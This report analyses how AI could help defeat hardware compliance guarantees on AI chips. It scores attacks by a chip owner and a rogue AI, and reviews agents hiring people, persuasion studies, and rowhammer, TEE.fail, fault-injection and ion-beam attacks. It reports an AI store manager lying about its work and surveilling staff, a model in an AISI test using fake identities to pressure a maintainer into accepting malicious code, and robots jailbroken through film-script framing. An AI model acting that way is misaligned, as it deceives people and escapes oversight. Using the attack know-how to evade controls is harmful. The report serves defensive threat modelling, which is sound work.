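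A human insider can walk out with a chip in a bag, so Pistillo and colleagues go too far, at least for hardware, when they call the insider risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. They also caution that behaviour in adversarial tests does not show how models will act once deployed. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies personnel security to AI, argues that conventional cyber security is necessary against outside attackers but cannot be the answer to AI insiders. Of the personnel measures, background checks would reveal little about a newly trained model, but monitoring may work better on models than on people, because an operator can test a copy thousands of times before trusting it.

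### Rescoring an attack

The attack-potential score can show which obstacles AI removes. In a presentation on security certification, Thiebeauld (2015) scored the theft of a cryptographic key from a secure element, a small tamper-resistant chip. The attacker records physical signals from the chip, such as its power use, and infers the key statistically. A similar attack on a flexHEG device could expose its signing key. The example's scores for time still match those in the version of the guidance that ENISA lists as applicable from December 2025.

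In each cell below, the first number is the score for working out the attack, and the second is the score for repeating it on another device. The first column of scores is Thiebeauld's. The second column assumes the same human attacker but a public design, which is what flexHEG's designers intend for the guarantee processor. The AI columns also assume a public design, and their scores are illustrative judgements.

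| Factor | Human, secret design | Human, public design | Owner using AI | Rogue AI with hired people | AI with its own laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 + 3 | 3 + 3 | 2 + 3 | 3 + 4 | 2 + 3 |
| Expertise | 5 + 2 | 5 + 2 | 2 + 0 | 2 + 2 | 0 + 0 |
| Knowledge of the design | 6 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 0 + 0 |
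| Total | 26 | 20 | 14 | 18 | 5 |

Publishing the design removes six points even without AI. The owner's AI then cuts the research time from under a month to under a week and replaces the expert. Someone competent still has to set up the equipment during the research, but afterwards an untrained worker can follow the AI's instructions. The Joint Interpretation Library's guidance already covers a similar case, in which an attack no longer requires expertise because other people have created easy-to-use tools and distributed them freely.

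The rogue AI's attack scores only two points below the human attacker's. Recruitment, deliveries and misunderstandings use up the time the AI saves on analysis, and lengthen each repetition of the attack from under a day to under a week. The AI also needs competent technicians throughout, because it sees the bench only through their cameras. The scale still understates the difficulty, because it adds no points for the risk that a helper calls the police. The security-box guidance counts the window of opportunity, and a rogue AI would do badly on that factor.

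The AI with its own laboratories already has the machines, so the equipment points can be removed from its score. An evaluator would still award them, because the official score rates the attack regardless of what a particular attacker owns. The same adjustment would apply to a state with a good laboratory. This AI therefore looks much like a state that never runs short of experts, and its five remaining points are all for time.

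AI makes less difference to how hard the attack is to repeat, which matters most for a fleet. The score for repetition falls from nine points to seven for an owner using AI and rises to ten for the rogue AI. Under the smartcard guidance, repetition generally scores no points for any attacker if the research phase reveals a master key that all the devices share, so each flexHEG device needs its own keys.

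Certifiers still describe attackers in human terms. OpenPRoT is an open-source project for firmware that protects keys and checks updates. Its *Threat Model* takes its attacker levels from the smartcard guidance and lists experts, proficient attackers and laymen. An owner who uses AI may employ only laymen and still get expert analysis.

### Which assumptions still hold

The assumption that AI weakens most is that experts are scarce. Suppose that opening one chip's casing and disabling its hardware guarantee takes one person 8 hours. Doing this to 100,000 chips would take 800,000 hours, the work of about 370 people for a year. A state might not have 370 specialists to spare, but it could hire that many ordinary technicians and have AI instruct them. Whether instruction would be enough depends on how much of the work requires practised manual skill.

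Whistleblowers also protect less against an owner using AI, because fewer people need to know. Alt and colleagues make a similar point about military coups, which would need the agreement of far fewer people if machines replaced soldiers. Suppose each person in a secret project has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. With forty analysts and ten technicians, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. If AI replaces the analysts, the chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. But on these numbers, an operation with 370 technicians would have almost no chance of staying secret. Whistleblowers therefore remain a strong protection against secretly opening a whole fleet by hand, but a much weaker one against opening ten chips.

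Deterrence still works on human owners, but designers can't rely on it against a rogue AI. The flexHEG study's goal is for circumvention to leave most actors worse off, but nobody can estimate what escaping the rules is worth to a system whose goals are unknown. Against such a system, the hardware has to physically prevent the violation, or people have to discover it in time to stop it.

Running more copies of a model does not make specialised tools less scarce. Someone with one suitable workstation can work on only one chip at a time, and laboratories that rent out such machines can check their customers. More copies also don't shorten the physical work on each chip, so designers gain more from a casing that takes a week to open than from one that is only difficult to understand. Robots would eventually weaken both protections, since an AI with factories could build more tools and run them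 in parallel.

Inspection works regardless of who attacked the chip, because a hole in the mesh looks the same whether a state's engineer or an AI's hired technician drilled it. It is especially useful against a rogue AI, since the chip owner has good reason to let inspectors in and help them count the chips. But inspectors can be bribed or deceived, and they can't enter a site if the AI controls the doors.

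## How much physical work can AI systems arrange today?

To get physical work done, a rogue AI has to hire people, persuade them to help, or take control of robots. A chip owner who uses AI already has staff and a building, so the evidence on these routes is mostly relevant to the rogue AI case.

### Hiring strangers

RentAHuman is an online marketplace that opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people. Software can search for workers by skill and place, post a task and release the payment without anyone opening the website. It connects through either an ordinary programming interface or the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February, 99 of which had come through these two channels. The median price was $25 per worker,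 excluding two joke listings of about a million dollars each.

A programmatic post may not come from an AI acting on its own, because a person can write a script that posts tasks or can approve each post that an agent drafts. So Mehta and Deshkumar looked for signs of automation. The median gap was four minutes between programmatic posts and 34 minutes between posts made on the website. The busiest programmatic account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Some listings told workers to send results to an address that exists only on the poster's computer, a mistake software is more likely to make than a person. These signs suggest that software wrote and posted the tasks, but they don't show who chose the goals. The count could also be too low, since an agent that operates the website through a browser looks like a human visitor.

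Two coders read every task independently and sorted the suspicious ones into six classes of abuse.

| Class of abuse | Tasks | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library and reporting its opening hours |
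| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with places for 500 workers |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Registering with a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

Seven simple rules, most of them keyword searches, flagged 52 of the 303 tasks (17.2 percent). The coders had judged all but one of the 52 to be abusive, although the six classes account for only 35 tasks. The rules flag things like shared passwords, bulk account creation and requests to move the conversation to another app. A request to collect a parcel and post it to another address would not trigger any of them.

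Few of the tasks led to completed work. Of the 303 tasks, 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. Another 37 were marked "completed", but 35 of those had no worker on record. That leaves about 50 tasks with a worker attached. One sentence in the paper gives the share of tasks filled or partly filled as 97.4 percent, but this contradicts the paper's own tables, which show that workers had filled 0.8 percent of the available places.

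Plenty of people were willing to do the work, and the median task drew 29 applications. One of the researchers applied to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. An Ars Technica reporter also earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). Landes's *Rent-a-Human* mentions a $40 parcel collection that attracted 30 applicants but remained undone. An AI that promptly chose an applicant and paid them would have done better than most of the early posters.

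By the summer the platform was larger, but people still posted most of the tasks. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks from a snapshot taken on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. The platform labeled 676 as posted by humans and 72 as posted by agents or bots, and those 72 came from 20 display names. Nobody can verify the labels. The 72 tasks also can't be compared with the 99 programmatic posts in February, because Mehta and Deshkumar counted those by the channel each post came through. They found that nearly every poster, including the programmatic ones, was labeled "human".

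About half of the tasks in the May snapshot required someone to act in the physical world, including 75 percent of those labelled as coming from agents and 45 percent of those labelled as coming from humans. YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis because much of it came from one category, research fieldwork. Posters had cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks, and the study did not observe whether workers finished the rest or were paid for them.

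Some errands have been confirmed. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, reports that someone in Budapest held up a sign for two hours for $70, and that someone in Porto walked in circles outside the city hall for €9. The Budapest customer was a human artist trying out the site, and nobody explained the Porto task. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. He said the jobs are basic because the company is focusing on work anyone can do.

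RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles and offers to send someone to collect a package or inspect a storefront. According to Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, an investor's profile of the company that includes its launch announcement, customers have used the service to pick up supplies, photograph shops and help run a laundromat managed by an AI. These are the company's own claims, but the tasks are ordinary enough to be believable.

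Splitting a project into small tasks can hide its purpose from the workers. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by a lawyer who signed up as a worker, describes a hypothetical AI agent that tracks someone's movements this way. One worker notes when a person leaves a building, another photographs an address, and a third records which car is parked outside. Only the agent can put the answers together, and it could write hundreds of such tasks in the time a person takes to write an email.

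Payment is harder to hide. The lawyer found that RentAHuman settles through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which require an account in somebody's name. A rogue AI would have to steal access to an account or persuade a person to lend theirs. Cryptocurrency might avoid this, and 13 of the tasks in the February sample were priced in it.

### Employing staff

Longer projects need workers who come back the next day. Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, has tested whether AI agents can manage such workers by putting the agents in charge of small businesses. At its Stockholm café, which opened in April 2026, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, instructs baristas through Slack. Mona began with a budget of $21,000 and brief instructions to make a profit, be friendly and work out the details.

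Mona handled the setup well. It arranged contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports. It also advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire, according to Andon Labs' account in Euronews (2026).

The daily running went worse. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists orders for 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days the agent ordered bread too late, and the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory, saying the agent lost track of old orders once they fell outside the text the model could take in at one time. Within about a month the café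 had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. It was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the model equalled or exceeded sales.

An attacker doesn't need to make a profit, so the café's losses matter less here than the staff, premises and supplies it obtained. Forgetting old orders would be more serious in a project lasting months, but better record-keeping could fix much of that.

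An AI agent called Luna hired two full-time workers at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Luna's own account, *On Running a Real Business*, describes approving stock orders and staff schedule changes without asking a human first. When a checkout tool broke, Luna couldn't work around the problem and had to report it to humans. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database, adds that Luna lied about what it had done, monitored employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake.

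In August, Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. According to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna recommended the dismissal, and humans reviewed it and carried it out.

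Both businesses rely on support from Andon Labs that a rogue AI could not count on. Fortune (2026) reports that the company, not the agent, formally employs the San Francisco workers and guarantees their pay. Landlords, wholesalers and permit offices could also see that they were dealing with a real company with a bank account and human directors. The experiments are therefore better evidence about an AI that has taken over a company's administration, or that has a company's help, than about one starting with nothing.

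### Persuasion and pressure

Guards, data centre technicians and delivery managers don't offer their access on a marketplace, so an AI would have to persuade or pressure them.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is stronger evidence than a survey of opinions because people gave up their own money. But a technician who removes a chip for a stranger, unlike a donor, breaks rules and risks their job. The study can't show how much of the AI's advantage, if any, would remain when the request is for a crime.

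The Institute (AISI) has also seen models pressure a real person without being told to. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times across several models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

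In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. A maintainer decides which changes such a project accepts, and the model created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve its code. A human maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it. AISI found no evidence of real harm and asked readers to treat the incident with caution because the test's design had encouraged the behaviour, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

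AISI later replayed the scenario and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the same model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic's own assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", and *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarised it as severe overreach.

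This attempt failed, but it took the model almost no effort, and a model could approach thousands of maintainers with different invented colleagues. Fake identities work best where people know one another only online. A data centre technician can ask in person whether the new supervisor exists. Fake identities could still weaken a rule that several people must approve an action, if some of the approvals arrive by email.

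### Robots

An AI that used robots instead of human helpers would avoid the risk of a helper telling someone. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes how quickly robots have improved at some tasks. In Beijing this year, a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than any human. The time in 2025 was more than two and a half hours. But the robot ran in its own lane on a route mapped in advance, and a support crew travelled behind it in case something broke.

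Barez and colleagues also tested whether text alone could make AI-controlled robots do dangerous things. Many new robots use the same kind of model as a chatbot to turn a spoken request into a plan of movements. The robots refused direct commands, such as an order to hit someone, but obeyed when the researchers presented the request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds of people as the best places for a bomb. The researchers needed no access to the robot's hardware or code.

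A rogue AI could try the same method on robots that belong to someone else, such as a machine that patrols a data centre or carries equipment between racks. Such a robot would have legitimate access to the building, which the AI lacks. However, the robot dog only had to find a place and go there. Cutting into a casing requires very fine control of force and position, and Barez thinks that current models are poor at physical judgement in real time. Factory robots, including those in chip plants, can be far more precise, but engineers set them up to repeat a particular task. Automated laboratories have a similar limitation, since a system built to move liquids between instruments cannot drill through metal.

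Robots still often fail with unfamiliar objects, so developers are paying people to record household chores as training data. Y Combinator lists this among RentAHuman's uses.

### Why a chip is harder than an errand

The café staff Mona hired could already make coffee, so the agent didn't have to teach them. Sometimes they had to correct the agent. In its first week, it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). For precise work on a chip, a rogue AI would need workers who already had the right skills or could learn them from its instructions. None of these experiments tested whether workers could learn such skills from an AI, which they would have to do for ordinary technicians to replace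 scarce specialists.

The eggs did little damage because someone objected before anything happened, and Mona could order something else. A secure enclosure is designed to allow no second attempt. Suppose opening one takes ten steps, and a worker performs each correctly 95 percent of the time. The job takes only slightly longer if the worker can repeat a failed step, but if any mistake destroys the chip, the chance of success is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. At 80 percent per step, it falls to about 11 percent, so the attacker would ruin roughly eight chips for each one opened. An owner with thousands of chips might accept those losses, but a rogue AI that needs one particular chip, such as the one it is running on, could not.

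Remote supervision makes mistakes more likely. RentAHuman's customers check the work by reviewing the proof the worker sends, and 37 percent of the tasks in YeckehZaare's snapshot asked for a photograph. A photograph can show that a shop is open or that a box has arrived, but not that a conductor inside a wall is still intact. Work that produces a digital signal is easier for an AI to check. If someone installs a network card in a computer that the AI can access, the AI can query the card and find out at once whether it works.

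The need for specialised tools is a further obstacle, because a worker hired for $25 brings no equipment except a phone. Mona's wholesale accounts suggest that an agent backed by a company could also open an account with a laboratory, though a laboratory has more reason than a bread wholesaler to ask what the customer is trying to do.

Most strangers hired through a marketplace can't get into a guarded site. They can photograph a data centre from the road, but they can't reach a rack inside it unless the site's staff accept a forged work order.

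A chip is also worth far more than the fee for carrying it, so a courier could gain by keeping it. Escrow, in which the platform holds the payment until the customer approves the work, keeps the customer from paying for nothing but doesn't prevent this theft. Human criminals deal with the risk by using people they know, making threats or promising more work, and an AI could try any of these. If an errand fails, the AI can hire someone else, but if a courier steals a scarce chip, the AI may not be able to replace it.

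The table compares jobs that an attack on a chip might involve with the closest evidence.

| Job | Closest evidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing a building, label or circuit board | Routine on RentAHuman | Within reach where the worker can legally go |
| Collecting and shipping a part | RentAHuman advertises parcel collection; Y Combinator lists supply pickups | Within reach, with some risk of loss |
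| Ordering ordinary parts and renting premises | Mona's suppliers, utilities and permits | Within reach for an AI with a company behind it |
| Fitting a standard part into an accessible computer | Ordinary repair work, and agents can hire staff | Probably within reach |
| Getting a helper into a guarded data centre | Donations in Hackenburg and colleagues; the failed pressure on a maintainer | Not shown |
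| Directing a novice through delicate work on a chip | None in these studies | Not shown |
| Opening a secure enclosure without triggering it | None in these studies | Not shown |
| Repeating that work across thousands of chips | Andon Labs' agents manage a handful of staff | Not shown |

A rogue AI might avoid the hardest of these jobs by paying a professional laboratory to do them. It would then need a convincing customer, a chip to send and enough money. Arranging these is closer to what Mona has done than drilling through a mesh is. The laboratory's staff would bring the skill and the tools, and would notice if a step failed. Whether the AI could afford this depends on how much it costs to attack a finished chip.

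## What does it take to probe or alter a finished chip?

Some attacks on finished hardware need only a program running on the machine, while others need an ion beam and days of laboratory work. A rogue AI would start with the software attacks, since it has to hire someone to carry out a physical attack. A chip owner can use either kind and will care more about the cost per chip.

### Attacks by software alone

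Rowhammer is a way of changing data in memory without writing to it. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly makes charge leak from cells in the neighbouring rows, which can change the bits they store. The memory renews every cell's charge about thirty times a second, so the attacker has to cause the error between two renewals. Researchers found the effect in ordinary computers more than ten years ago and have since used it to take over whole machines.

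In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics card. GPU memory takes about four times as long to respond as a CPU's, which is too slow for a single stream of reads, so they ran many streams in parallel. They flipped eight bits on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card. A single flip in the right place cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percent. One flip can do this much damage because of how the models' weights are stored. In the 16-bit format used here, changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2^16, so 0.5 becomes 32,768.

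An attacker needs control of the machine to bypass a chip's rules, and ruining a model doesn't provide it. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how to get that control by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. A program that can edit its own page tables can reach other programs' memory, including that of the privileged driver software on the CPU.

NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory as the defence. It stores check bits that can repair one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. This was enough while attacks caused only a few flips, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to cause far more. Memory chips track heavily used rows and renew the charge of their neighbours early, so attackers also read decoy rows. In earlier GPU attacks, each decoy took as much time as a real target. Lin and colleagues discovered that the memory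 on these cards applies its protection only about once every 72 refresh commands, so they could read the real targets most of the time and save a burst of decoys for when the protection was due. On the A6000, the count rose from about 16 flips per gigabyte in 2025 to more than 114,000.

With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same block. Three flips can get past the error correction undetected. Two make the card shut down, but only after about 10 milliseconds. On computers that leave a common memory safeguard off, the attacker can finish in less than one millisecond. After four days of preparation, Lin and colleagues gained access to the machine's memory in under two minutes, which allowed them to take full control of the machine. The attack can also make a card look defective. Within 18 hours, the A6000 had recorded enough errors to qualify for a warranty replacement. An owner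 who has to account for every chip could use such errors to explain why some had left service.

The attack has not worked on the largest AI chips. Lin and colleagues flipped no bits in the high-bandwidth memory they tested, the type NVIDIA uses in the A100 and H100, or in newer versions of the A6000's memory type. They think later work could extend their method to newer GPUs. The guarantee processor in a flexHEG device should therefore keep its rules and keys in memory that the AI chip cannot read or write.

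A second software attack targets attestation directly. AMD's server processors sign their attestation reports with a key derived from a secret seed stored in fuses on the chip. The processor applies a one-way function to the seed many times, with more repetitions for older firmware. Someone who breaks into old firmware can therefore work out the keys for even older versions, but not the current one. This protection fails if anyone learns the seed.

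Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. They ran their own code on the chip's security processor through a flaw that AMD had listed in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. AMD had blocked programs from reading the critical fuses but had not properly blocked writing to them, which let Shen and Qin recover the seed. With the seed, they can sign a valid report for any firmware version, including one the chip isn't running.

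Shen and Qin installed their firmware through the server's remote management controller, so the attack requires no physical access. They demonstrated it only on the Milan generation, the first to use this key system, but a rogue AI with administrator rights on such a server could forge the server's reports without hiring anyone. A secure enclosure's sensors would not detect the attack, because it arrives as a firmware update.

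### Brief access to a circuit board

Trusted execution environments encrypt the data they keep in memory, so someone who taps the wires sees only scrambled values. In 2025, researchers bypassed this encryption three times with an interposer, a small board placed between two components to read or alter the signals between them. Each time, they placed it between the processor and a memory module.

All three attacks exploit the same weakness. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an attacker who can't read the result can still recognise it when it appears again. An earlier Intel design for consumer computers resisted these attacks by changing the encryption with every write, but it could protect only a small amount of memory. Intel gave up the changing encryption so that servers could encrypt up to a terabyte.

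WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, passively records encrypted values and builds a dictionary that matches them to the original data. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* concludes that WireTap made it drastically cheaper to exploit limits of Intel's protection that experts already knew about. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory signals instead. It makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks permitted. The board it uses cost less than €50. According to KU Leuven, data centre maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving any trace.

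The first two attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, works on DDR5, which current servers use. In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe building the interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

They used it to steal the key an Intel processor uses to sign its attestation reports. Signing with this key involves multiplying by a secret number. The processor handles the secret a few bits at a time and, for each group of bits, fetches an entry from a table prepared in memory. A group of four bits, for instance, selects one of 16 entries. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the encrypted entries and matched each fetched value against it. Each match revealed another group of bits, and they recovered the whole key from a single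 signature.

With the key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports on any computer. NVIDIA's GPU protection also failed, although nobody had touched a GPU, because it relies on the CPU's protected area to attest to the rest of the machine. The researchers passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran AI workloads with no protection while still passing the check.

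Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack", although the attacker must also control the operating system. A chip's owner already has that control, and a rogue AI might gain it remotely. The AI would then need one person with access to the server for a few minutes. TEE.fail is therefore a more realistic job for a hired helper than any attack that involves a drill, provided that someone else has built and tested the interposer. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the researchers have published the interposer's schematics.

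In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the encryption in its current processors, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

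Schneier objects that these protected areas are supposed to guard against physical access. The companies' documents do exclude physical attacks, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) on memory interposers notes that threat models for this technology have always done so. The exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud provider, because the provider's guards keep strangers away from the machines. It makes no sense for a hardware compliance guarantee, because the guards work for the chip owner whom the guarantee is meant to restrain. Some blockchain services have already run into this problem because they let anyone join with a home computer that presents a valid report, and TEE.fail defeated several of them.

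These prices apply to servers with no secure enclosure. With a flexHEG device, an owner would have to get past the casing's sensors before fitting an interposer. Putting an inspector's seal on an ordinary server is cheaper than using such a casing, but seals have done badly in tests. From the 1990s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested many kinds, including ones for cargo and nuclear material, and could defeat nearly all of them with cheap, widely available tools, often in minutes. The team members were experts and could practise on spare seals, but a chip owner could practise too, and an AI could help with planning.

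### Work in a laboratory

The best recent evidence about attacks on the chip itself comes from the RP2350, a small processor with several security features that costs far less than an AI accelerator. Raspberry Pi launched it in August 2024 and offered $10,000 to anyone who could read a secret stored inside it. The company also published the chip's start-up code, much as flexHEG's designers want to publish theirs. Nobody won in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries, and a team the company had hired found another weakness. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes all five attacks.

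Four of them inject faults. If the supply voltage drops for a moment, the transistors slow down, and the chip may store a wrong value or skip an instruction. Skipping the right instruction can bypass a security check. It is hard to disturb the chip enough to cause a useful mistake without crashing it.

Aedan Cullen cut the power to the RP2350 chip's permanent memory just after it had read a known test value. The memory kept returning that value in place of the real security settings, which happened to switch the debugging tools back on. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) on the chip estimates that this attack takes well under $1,000 of equipment. Marius Muench used a voltage drop to make the chip skip an instruction and run code without checking its signature. He called the work "a multi-month project" with many dead ends.

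The chip has detectors that halt it when the voltage is abnormal. Kévin Courdesses avoided them by grinding away part of the packaging and firing a laser at the back of the silicon. He built the laser system himself, and Keysight cites it as an example of how such systems have fallen below €1,000. The hired team, Hextree, got past the detectors with electromagnetic pulses, which disturb only a small area of the chip. Afterwards Raspberry Pi said it had overestimated the effectiveness of its detectors, the difficulty of causing several faults in a row, and the cost of laser attacks. A flexHEG casing would have similar sensors, so its designers could make similar mistakes.

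The fifth attack needed a proper laboratory. The RP2350 keeps its keys in antifuses, which the manufacturer or customer sets permanently by applying a voltage. Makers had claimed for years that antifuses were much harder to read than other memory, according to *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, by Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues at the security company IOActive. The team exposed the memory and scanned it with a focused ion beam, which charged the cells so that connected and unconnected ones looked different in the image. The basic method shows only whether at least one bit in each pair is set, but the team thinks an attacker could read each bit individually with more effort.

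IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on test chips, then one to two days for each target. An ion-beam machine costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy, but renting one with a qualified operator costs $400 to $600 an hour, according to Keysight.

| Attack | Physical work | Cost or time | Result |
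|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer on a workstation GPU | None | Four days' preparation, then minutes | Control of the host computer |
| Seed extraction from AMD Milan | None | Administrator control of the server | Forged attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Fitting a board beside the memory | Under €50 | Access to protected data |
| TEE.fail | Fitting a board beside the memory | Under $1,000; minutes on site | Forged reports for CPUs and GPUs |
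| Voltage fault on the RP2350 | Wiring to the chip's power supply | Under $1,000; possibly months to develop | Secret extracted |
| Laser fault on the RP2350 | Exposing the back of the silicon | Under €1,000 for the laser system | Unsigned code runs |
| Ion-beam reading of the RP2350 | Preparing and scanning the bare chip | One to two weeks, then one to two days per chip | Stored bits read in pairs |

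Bypassing the rules built into an AI chip is harder than reading a key, because the chip has to work afterwards. In principle, an attacker could use an ion beam to rewire the chip around the circuit that enforces the rules. But the RP2350's memory is made with a 40-nanometre process, and leading AI chips use processes many generations newer. Their wires are much finer and lie under more layers, so an operator has to cut deeper and more precisely to reach one without damaging its neighbours. IOActive had not tried its reading technique on other processes, though it expects the technique to work on antifuse memories in general. Even if it does, reading a key from a newer chip would not show that anyone could rewire one and keep it running.

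Careful design can also resist attack well. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 to anyone who could recover a key from its hardened encryption software by measuring the chip's power use. The software splits each sensitive value into random parts and shuffles the order of its operations. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that nobody had succeeded after almost six months. The company then switched off the shuffling to make the task easier and extended the deadline to the end of October 2026. A modest prize can't show what a state would achieve, but the software had already lasted longer than the company's first chip defences, which hobbyists broke within five months.

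### How much of the skill can AI supply?

AI is most likely to shorten the trial-and-error part of this work, where Muench spent months on dead ends. A voltage fault has three main settings: how far the voltage drops, when, and for how long. Useful combinations are rare and vary between devices, so attackers may need thousands of attempts to find one.

Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchLab*, automated this search at the testing company Keysight. Their program sets up an attempt, observes whether the chip carried on normally, crashed or made a mistake, and uses the result to choose the next settings. It uses older machine-learning methods, not a language model. In every trial it found the kind of fault they wanted. For attacks on encryption and on the order in which a program runs, it needed 2 to 85 times fewer attempts than existing search methods. On a password check, the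 existing methods found nothing in 5,000 attempts. One version also repeated successful faults 7 to 21 times more often than the alternatives.

All of this took place on three copies of one test board, after people had connected the equipment. Hossain and colleagues exclude the work of finding a way to inject the voltage, along with lasers, ion beams and anything else that requires opening the chip's package.

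Two reports suggest that language models can help with the same search. *Glitching Edge AI*, Cyberedio's listing for a course taught by two of the engineers behind GlitchLab, describes agents that adjust voltage faults overnight on a commercial AI processor until the processor detects objects that aren't there. In *AI go Beep Boop!*, Laurie (2026) recounts succeeding in seven minutes after a conversation with ChatGPT, following six weeks of failed attempts. Laurie is a well-known hardware hacker who already had a working setup, so this is weak evidence of what ChatGPT could do for a beginner, but it does suggest that better advice can save an expert weeks of searching.

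Language models have also begun to analyse physical measurements. In *Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures*, Gurram, Idowu and colleagues (2026) had an agent look for traces of an encryption key in a programmable chip's power use. The chip carried out all the rounds of encryption at once, so the signals overlapped and hid one another. The standard analysis produced a correlation of only about 0.11 between the predicted and measured power use, which was too weak to be useful. The agent then subtracted a baseline measurement to remove the overlapping signals, which raised the peak correlation above 0.318 for all 16 bytes of the data it was tracking. A stronger correlation shows that information leaks, but recovering an unknown key takes further work. The result matters here mainly because the agent found another method when the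 standard one failed.

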